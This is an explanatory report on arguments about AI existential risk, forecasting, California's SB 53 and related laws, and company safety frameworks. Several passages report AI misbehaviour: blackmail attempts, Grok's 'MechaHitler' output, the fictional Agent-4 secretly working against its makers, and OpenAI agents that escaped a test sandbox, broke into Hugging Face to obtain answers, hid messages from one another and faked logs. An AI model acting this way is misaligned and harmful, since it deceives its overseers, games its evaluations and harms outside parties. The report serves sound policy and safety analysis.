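In a LessWrong reply to the essay, S.K. points out that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model that wanted everyone dead would gain nothing by trying today. Current models can also often tell when someone is testing them. If these points hold, we would see few plots whether or not the theory was right.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats the absence of a catastrophe so far as a refutation. If an engineer warns that a dam will burst when the water reaches 50 metres, a dry valley tells you very little while the water is at 20 metres. But the engineer could still test samples of the concrete, and you would be right to ask for the results. Barnett and colleagues accept that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence, and are asking for something more like the concrete tests.

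S.K. also disputes whether the six behaviours are human. xAI had told its model Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, but hardly any person would respond to that instruction by becoming MechaHitler. S.K. adds that human motives wouldn't be very reassuring, since making AI safe might then be as hard as it would have been to stop Germans from supporting the Nazis. This seems right, but neither side defines what would distinguish an alien motive from a human one, so both can claim the same blackmail attempt as evidence.

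Some readers of the essay objected that an argument about the future can be logical rather than empirical. It can, but the conclusion of a logical argument is only as reliable as its premises, and several premises of this one are about how training works.

A prediction of doom can be hard to test and still be true. The claim that superintelligence would be safe is just as hard to test now, and the two claims can't both be false. The lack of tests is a reason to be less confident. That is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky and Soares than for more moderate pessimists, because Yudkowsky and Soares consider it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI would share our preferences. But their advice not to build superintelligence could still be right even if they were much less confident. S.K. argues that even a 20 per cent chance of genocide, with an 80 per cent chance of utopia, would be reason enough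 not to build it.

### Kokotajlo's argument from symmetry

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already defended MIRI against this charge in online discussions. One critic argued that anyone who is 99 per cent sure of doom because they understand intelligence deeply should be able to make other surprising predictions first. If someone predicted that an asteroid would destroy civilisation, we would want to know where in the sky to look before we moved underground.

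Kokotajlo replied that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. They are falsifiable relative to each other if people can expect to find evidence that favours one over the other. People who feared AI had disagreed with those who thought artificial general intelligence was impossible in our lifetimes, and events had favoured the worried side. But those who feared AI made the same predictions as people who expected the technology to arrive and turn out to be safe. Kokotajlo argued that neither of these two groups can accuse the other of being unfalsifiable, because the charge applies equally to both.

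Other participants preferred the ordinary definition, on which a theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. On this definition, falsifiability is a property of a single theory, and a theory can be unfalsifiable even when its negation is falsifiable. No number of days without Jesus's return would contradict the belief that he will return eventually, but his return would contradict the belief that he never will.

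An invented example with three theories shows what each definition captures. Suppose researchers plan to test next year whether leading models try to avoid being shut down, and you think these theories are equally likely:

| Theory | Chance that models resist shutdown in the test | Your belief before | Your belief if they don't resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud doom: AI will kill everyone, and will probably misbehave first | 90% | 33% | 9% |
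| Quiet doom: AI will kill everyone, with or without warning signs | 50% | 33% | 45% |
| No doom: AI will never kill everyone, though it may misbehave | 50% | 33% | 45% |

The test can't distinguish quiet doom from no doom, so Kokotajlo is right that it gives a believer in no doom no advantage. But under the ordinary definition, the two predictions do differ. A catastrophe would contradict the prediction of no doom, even if nobody survived to notice, while nothing could ever contradict the prediction of quiet doom, because it has no deadline.

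The total probability of doom also falls, from 67 to 55 per cent. Someone who believed in loud doom can fairly switch to quiet doom after the test, but should become less confident of doom overall. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of switching theories while staying just as confident.

Kokotajlo also had an answer to the religious example. If a theory implies that an event has some chance of happening each day, every day without it is slight evidence against the theory. Someone equally divided between an annual hazard of 5 per cent and no hazard should, after ten safe years, lower their belief in the hazard from 50 to about 37 per cent. This doesn't help much with the book, because its claim applies only once superintelligence exists, so safe years before then don't count against it.

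### No outcome, no date, no early predictions

People use "unfalsifiable" for at least three different faults:

| Fault | Example | Does the book have it? | Could a better definition cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No observable outcome | "Humanity will lose most of its potential" | No | Yes, by naming something people could check |
| No date | "AI will kill everyone" | Yes | Yes, if the forecaster will commit to a deadline |
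| No predictions before the outcome | "AI will seem safe until it kills us" | To a large extent | No |

Yudkowsky and Soares could add the missing deadline to their book's prediction without saying when superintelligence will arrive. They could say, for instance, that everyone will be dead within ten years of its arrival.

They would then need a test for whether superintelligence had arrived, which is where the book most needs better definitions. Suppose a company builds an AI that outperforms every scientist, and twenty years later everyone is alive and well. A defender of the book could say that the system wasn't quite superintelligent, or that the company's techniques weren't "remotely like" those of 2025. The word "conclusively" in RAND's hypothesis allowed a similar defense. Yudkowsky and Soares could rule out such defenses of their prediction by listing tasks that a superintelligence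 must be able to do and changes in technique that would void the prediction.

The missing early predictions have to come from the theory, which must imply something about models that people can already study. A definition could only make such predictions easier to check, for example by specifying which motives count as alien.

Better definitions might not settle much of the wider argument either. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. It identified 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI and compared the optimistic ones with the pessimistic. The disagreements came mainly from differing forecasts and beliefs about causes. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree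 about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

The study may understate disagreements about words. Speakers left about 40 per cent of their definitional premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them. But if you think AI failures will be recoverable and I don't, we will still disagree even if we agree on the meaning of "catastrophe".

### Can forecasters earn trust?

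The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to putting probabilities on such claims, at least when governments might act on them. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a number in only three ways. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but no past case resembles extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because physics and thousands of small impacts show how often large ones should occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which leaves the public to trust the forecaster's track record.

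They also argue that a track record wouldn't reveal someone who exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the more accurate forecaster would get the better Brier score.

That number depends heavily on the set-up. Narayanan and Kapoor have the two forecasters answer different questions, and only about one question in a hundred concerns an event with a chance below 1 per cent. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. A test of only rare events could be much shorter. Suppose someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. They should expect about ten to happen, but almost certainly none will. So it is possible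 to catch someone who exaggerates small risks, though it takes a lot of work.

The lack of similar cases is a more serious problem, because a good record of forecasting volcanic eruptions and bank failures wouldn't show that someone could forecast superintelligence.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026) makes the broader complaint that no one can correct a p(doom) by checking it against the world. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone could check the records and show him if he was wrong. But neither survival nor disaster would prove a p(doom) of 30 per cent wrong, just as survival wouldn't refute Hubinger.

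This is true of a 30 per cent forecast, but less true of extreme ones. If someone were 99.9 per cent sure that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and people were still alive in 2031, few would take their next forecast seriously. Yudkowsky's view is extreme enough to test in this way, but it doesn't include a date.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities are useful even for unique events, because people can compare how much new evidence would change their estimates. In the essay's example, a sceptic puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10 per cent. If AI helped someone shut down the American power grid for a day, the sceptic might raise the estimate to one in a thousand, while the worried person, who had expected something of the kind, might raise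 it only to 10.2 per cent.

The figures the essay gives its sceptic are inconsistent. The sceptic starts with a risk of one in a million, but gives the attack a 1 per cent chance and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. Those last two figures imply a starting risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's figure. This error helps the essay's case, because anyone can find it without waiting for a catastrophe. But consistency is a weak test, because both people could make their figures consistent and still be badly wrong about AI.

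The essay's real-world example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Metaculus forecast rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that a crowd can forecast an unusual event, though the Metaculus question was clear and had a deadline, and forecasters could learn from many other invasions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on their site, then called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The question is fair, because forecasts too poor to justify a restriction are also too poor to show that it would backfire.

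Bets meant to make people accountable for predictions of extinction have the same problem as tournament prizes, because anyone who bet on extinction and won couldn't collect. Two commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed a way round this. The sceptic would pay the worried person $1,000 immediately. If the world was still normal at the end of 2034, the worried person would pay back $2,000, adjusted for growth in global share prices. The sceptic put extinction this century far below 1 per cent, but guessed that there was a 25 per cent chance of not getting the money back for ordinary reasons, so the terms of the bet would reflect the sceptic's trust in a stranger more than the risk from AI.

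### A scenario with dates

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors took the opposite approach to Yudkowsky and Soares. Their scenario, *AI 2027*, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and dates each stage. The company has its first AI agent in mid-2025. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human and secretly works against its makers. In one ending the company notices this in time and slows down. In the other it races on, and AI kills everyone in 2030.

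The scenario's dates make its predictions checkable. In February 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the measures they could quantify was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. At that pace, Agent-4 would arrive around the end of 2028 instead of September 2027. They were grading their own predictions, but anyone who disagrees can repeat the exercise, which isn't possible with the book.

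A date can also make a forecast look more definite than it is. The scenario's forecasters regarded 2027 as the single most likely year, but thought it more likely than not that the real events would come later. If 2027 passes without an Agent-4, the story will have been wrong, but the probabilities they gave could still have been right. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists 14 common errors in forecasts of this kind, including remembering the estimate but forgetting the error bars.

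The 65 per cent also measures only how fast AI is improving. The predictions for 2025 hardly tested the scenario's more important claim, that AI will turn against its makers. AI 2027 does give one useful clue in advance. As S.K. notes, OpenBrain's researchers miss the early signs of misalignment because the AI no longer reasons in text that people can read. AI 2027 acknowledges that if AI systems still reason in mostly honest English when they automate AI research, misalignment will be much easier to spot and the story should be more optimistic. Researchers could check this well before any catastrophe, and it is the kind of early prediction that Barnett and colleagues wanted from the book.

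### Testing smaller claims

Several proposals from 2026 would replace the question of whether AI will kill everyone with smaller ones. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring three probabilities: that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour while they can still do something about it, that they stop it once they have detected it, and that essential services recover after a specified disruption. Each study would have to state which system it tested, for how long and what counted as success.

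Suppose tests found that a company detected 90 per cent of dangerous actions in time and stopped 80 per cent of those, or 72 per cent overall. Optimists and pessimists could both learn from this result, but they couldn't convert it into a probability of extinction, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge, because a stronger AI might be much better at hiding, and recovering from a local failure differs from recovering from the collapse of civilisation.

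Cosmos Institute similarly wants researchers to propose claims that evidence could disprove, for instance that models which pass a safety test will behave differently when conditions change. Governments could then pay for several approaches at once and require visible results before spending more. This is a sensible way to fund research, but it may not help with a decision that can't wait for the results, such as whether to ban superintelligence.

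Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, is more concerned with who does the checking, and proposes eight rules for safety research. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, match the strength of each claim to the evidence, keep a list of what they don't know, and have at least one independent team try to break any major safety result. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an audit or an outside attempt to refute its main claim. With so few papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie also coded the papers alone.

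These rules would be at least as demanding for optimists. A company that says its model is safe is claiming that something will not happen, and Navaie points out that no finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose AI might do. Barnett and colleagues' own prediction, that people will be able to find and fix problems as AI gets stronger, has no date either. They could make it testable by naming a kind of failure, in a system too weak to take over, that would convince them the fixes had stopped working.

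## Laws that define catastrophe by deaths and dollars

California's main law on advanced AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines by the number of casualties, the cost of the damage and what the AI model did. It doesn't mention existential risk or extinction. A judge could apply most of this definition without deciding what humanity's future is worth. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked another company, but a state official said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold.

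### SB 53's definition

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets five conditions for a catastrophic risk:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. A developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, would "materially contribute" to the harm.
3. The harm is either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses and damage of over $1 billion.
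4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so harm from a model trained with fewer doesn't count, however capable the model is. The law also excludes harm from information people could easily find elsewhere, harm from lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model didn't materially contribute. It doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

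This definition specifies several details that claims of existential risk usually leave open, including the outcome, its severity and AI's causal role, but not how likely the harm must be or within what period. Suppose a company's testers think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a new model will help someone kill 1,000 people with a nerve agent. The death toll is about twenty times the threshold, but the law doesn't say how large a chance must be to count as "material", so the company has to make the first judgement itself.

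The words "single incident" can matter as much as the number 50. If ten unconnected poisoners each used the same model to make a chemical weapon and killed ten people, 100 people would die, but no incident would reach the threshold.

### What companies must do

Most of the duties fall on large developers, which are those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, with summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

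Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

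The law requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks but doesn't prescribe particular standards, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. A large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties.

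No penalty under SB 53 depends directly on the harm. If a model contributed to 60 deaths, but its developer had followed its own framework and reported the deaths on time, the developer would owe nothing under the law. Victims might still be able to sue under other laws.

### New York, the EU and a federal law of 2022

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced the term "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk". The threshold for critical harm was 100 deaths or serious injuries. The law firm Davis Polk reports that an office in the state's Department of Financial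 Services will administer the act and share enforcement with New York's attorney general. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that the office can also adopt rules to implement the act. It could therefore clarify some borderline cases without a new statute.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "systemic risk" without setting a threshold in deaths or dollars. A systemic risk comes from the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, is capable enough to pose such risks. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the act's voluntary code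 of practice must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", as quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*. This is the narrow meaning that Swoboda and colleagues later proposed, and it leaves out permanent disempowerment. The definition also sets no minimum probability, so it covers almost any imaginable route to extinction. The act separately defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm human civilisation or set it back worldwide.

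Vague terms do less damage in this act because it puts no duties on AI companies. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of these risks, and the department published the first one in 2024. The version of the bill that a committee sent to the Senate listed intentional and accidental threats from "emerging technologies" among its examples, but didn't name AI.

| Law | Outcome | Threshold | Time window | Enforcer |
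|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Casualties or property damage after a listed kind of conduct by a model | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion, in one incident | None | Attorney general |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | None | Financial services department and attorney general |
| AI Act (EU) | Harm to health, safety, rights or society, or other large effects on the EU market | "Significant", with no number | None | European Commission |
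| 2022 act (United States) | Human extinction, or serious harm to civilisation worldwide | No survivors for extinction, no number for the rest | 30 years for the experts' estimates | None, because it only requires government assessments and planning |

### Three events under SB 53

SB 53 covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts more or less alone or evades someone's control. Suppose a cyberattack on a payments company causes $2 billion in damage. If a frontier model planned and carried out the attack without meaningful human oversight, the attack almost certainly qualifies, and the developer has to report it. The attack probably doesn't qualify if criminals directed the model at every step.

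The $2 billion also has to be a loss of property, which doesn't include a fall in the company's share price. If that fall made up $1.2 billion of the total, the remaining $800 million would be below the threshold. Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data could count, but a court might have to decide whether lost sales do.

A model could escape its developer's control without harming anyone. The law's list of conduct includes evading control, so a company's framework must address that possibility if an escape could foreseeably kill more than 50 people. But the company may not have to report a harmless escape, because the law defines reportable incidents separately. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm: theft or alteration of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that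 has materialised, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls. It counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

A close real example occurred in 2026, when OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability in a sealed-off computing environment. They found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers. Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the fourth definition to the case in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The pair thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, and that the test arguably wasn't designed to elicit that behaviour. They were most doubtful that the incident showed a material increase in catastrophic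 risk, because it caused limited financial damage and no injuries. New York and Illinois use the same wording.

In August Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Later that month an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The findings make the case for deception stronger than it was when Arnold and Llerena were writing or at the time of the hearing. They might also strengthen the case that catastrophic risk had increased, since a model is more dangerous if it can hide an attack. But a spokesperson for the emergency office later told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

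Arnold and Llerena's best objection is that the developer has to know too much before it must report. Finding out whether a model was being deceptive or how much the risk has risen may take an investigation, but reports are meant to help the government decide whether to investigate. The EU's code avoids some of this problem because it treats a model copying its own weights out of a company as a serious breach that must be reported, even if no one is hurt.

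The third event is a slow loss of human influence over institutions, of the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe. Over twenty years, companies hand their management to AI, the government stops needing most of its officials, and elections continue but change very little. SB 53 doesn't cover this, for several reasons. Nobody dies, property values may rise, and there is no single incident. The models do what their owners ask, so they don't evade control, and they do nothing that would be a crime if a person did it. The law also explicitly excludes the risk where the federal government is lawfully automating its own work.

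Even a threshold of one death and one dollar would miss a process in which nobody dies and nothing is damaged. Removing the words "single incident" would help with accumulative risk, where many small disruptions add up, but only if those disruptions caused casualties or damage through one of the listed kinds of conduct. The EU's reference to "society as a whole" could cover the slow loss of influence. But a regulator would have to show which model caused the loss and when the effect became significant, and the definition gives little guidance on either.

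### Enforcement so far

The escape from OpenAI led to no mandatory report, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over it on 16 November 2026. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, neither of which requires 50 casualties. The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, despite knowing the models were dangerous, and of misleading the public about its safeguards. OpenAI has said that it is building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring.

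According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If SB 53 had required a report for each loss of control, and OpenAI had failed to file 50 of them, the maximum penalty would have been $50 million. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might also matter more than the money.

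Four days earlier, several advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, so in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups ask a court to order the companies to change their conduct.

In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, Fortune reported, but that dispute was about whether the company had followed its own framework. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Outsiders cannot easily check compliance because incident reports and internal risk assessments are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year, starting in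 January 2027.

### Is fifty deaths the wrong measure?

A threshold of 50 deaths, about one in 160 million of the world's population, can help address extinction risk, which partly inspired the law. A model that could kill everyone in one incident could also kill 51 people, so a company that looks for the smaller danger has a fair chance of finding the larger one. The state also needs a threshold well below extinction because nobody would be left to enforce the law afterward. This threshold is likely to come up in a real case, since the Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought AI would probably cause an event of roughly that size or larger by 2050.

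A low threshold also produces evidence earlier. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. Governments that regulate AI too early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. The law is meant to give governments better information about those risks. Ziosi and colleagues still want California to ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that automates AI research.

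The same goal supports the critics' case for a lower reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena point out that if companies report only disasters with mass casualties, the government will learn nothing it couldn't have learned from the news. They want companies to report unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and security failures before anyone is hurt, and would keep the narrower definitions for more burdensome disclosures. This seems right, because telling officials about an escape within two weeks takes a few hours of staff time, while having to stop using a model may lose a company a great deal of money. There is no reason for the same level of harm to trigger both requirements.

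Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. That bill would also have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, but in August 2026 the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

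The numbers are arbitrary. SB 1047 would have used $500 million for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, half of SB 53's figure, and New York moved from 100 casualties to 50 without any new discovery about AI. SB 53 does not include a reason for choosing 50. Treating 50 casualties and $1 billion as equivalent implies $20 million a person, whether that person is killed or seriously injured. But speed limits are arbitrary too, and drivers are better off with a limit of 50 than with an instruction not to drive "drastically" fast. Legislators can change the number if it turns out to be wrong. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers every year, but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

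The more serious complaint is that deaths and dollars measure only some of what people fear. A careful company could meet every requirement of SB 53 while helping to build an economy in which people had no influence. Covering that outcome would probably require a different kind of law with its own measurements, such as how many important government decisions people can still review and reverse. Adding "or loss of human influence" to SB 53's definition would introduce a term as vague as Bostrom's "potential", and companies could dispute penalties by arguing that its meaning was unclear.

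A better definition wouldn't solve the separate problem of enforcement. Before the law took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Events have partly confirmed this. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it, and the public learned of OpenAI's role because the company chose to disclose it.

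### The bills in Congress

The word "existential" has returned in the campaign for a federal law. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked for safety standards set and enforced by the government, and for mandatory independent audits. Neither request depends on what "existential" means, so a senator who doubted that AI could cause extinction could still support both.

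*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and each would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors released an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

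With evaluations of this kind, a regulator could treat a model as dangerous because of what it did in a test, before it had killed anyone or damaged anything. The regulator's judgement would then depend heavily on what the tests measured and what result counted as a failure. Evaluators can test whether a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen. It would be much harder to test how far a model will reduce people's influence over their government, since that depends on how millions of people and organisations use the model.

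The timing of the evaluation also matters. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That requirement alone wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened during an internal test and one of the two models involved hadn't been released. The SAFE AI Act would better address such an attack, since it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face might have had a claim under that liability rule even though nobody was injured.

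The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Such limits could do more than SB 53 to address a slow loss of influence, because they could give institutions more time to adapt as AI takes over human work. The government would still have to decide how to measure capabilities and how much growth to allow.

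## Company safety thresholds and who can enforce them

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frontier safety frameworks they publish, so a company's legal obligations depend heavily on what it has written. These frameworks set capability thresholds based on abilities that testers can measure now, such as helping a biology graduate grow a known pathogen, because nobody can run an experiment to see whether AI will cause a pandemic that ends civilisation. The company chooses the thresholds and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches them. It also designs most of the tests and judges the results.

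### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the UK government, each framework would explain when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them. In the most extreme circumstances, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below their thresholds.

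According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company would decide for itself which risks were intolerable, taking advice from governments and others "as appropriate". A company could therefore keep its promise by setting its thresholds high. If it considered only a risk of a million deaths intolerable, it could release a model it expected to help someone kill a thousand people.

Thresholds agreed between governments would have removed much of this freedom, but the companies still use their own. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries at the same summit agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons.

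### Three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026. The table compares it with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Catastrophic risk", such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | "Severe harm" | "Severe harm" |
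| Figures | None, but COVID-19 is the yardstick for new weapons | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
| First biological threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons | Meaningful help for people with basic technical training to create known threats | Enough help for people with low to medium resources to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
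| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

The first two companies describe nearly the same ability but connect it to different amounts of harm. An attack that killed 500 people would be ten times California's casualty threshold of 50 but still below OpenAI's. Anthropic's yardstick for new weapons is COVID-19. Countries have reported about seven million deaths from it, which is 140,000 times California's threshold.

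These differences matter less during testing, because the companies measure what a model can do, not how many people it could help kill. All three would worry about a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, whether the novice was likely to kill 60 people or 6,000. Severity matters more when a company decides which abilities to test.

Anthropic also has thresholds for AI that automates research and for AI that could sabotage its surroundings in a way that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Both are relevant to a permanent loss of human control, but neither measures how much influence people have left. Gradual disempowerment by systems that do exactly what their owners ask could therefore go unnoticed.

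### Opus 5.5 and the lower threshold

Anthropic calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 is the one in the table, where "basic technical training" means something like an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use it in place of one of the world's perhaps only few hundred leading specialists, and complete every step from designing such a weapon to spreading it.

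In CB-2, Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline is useful because if Anthropic compared each model with the previous year's, a series of small improvements might never count as a large one.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the tests before the model's September release, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The main evidence in the card's summary is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already placed between the two thresholds, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

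The decision about Opus 5.5 therefore depended on an earlier one, which was also uncertain. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic held its judgement on CB-2 "with some uncertainty". For Mythos 5, released in June, it had called the same judgement much less clear than for previous models, according to the copy of that system card in *Claude Fable 5*. Comparing each model with the previous one is quick and often sensible, but an error in the first judgement can carry over to every later model.

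Anthropic can treat a model as having reached CB-1 without proving that it has. This is reasonable because treating a model as CB-1 by mistake mostly inconveniences biologists whose harmless questions get blocked, while failing to recognize one that has reached CB-1 could help someone make a weapon.

### Mythos 5.2 and the higher threshold

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and judged that it also fell short of the CB-2 threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's evidence from an exercise in which people used the model on two difficult scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other involving rare earths.

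Some of the results suggest that the model is very capable. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants across the two scenarios, 27 thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it.

Other results suggest that the model is a poor substitute for a specialist. No report had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were when it had made only minor changes to existing work.

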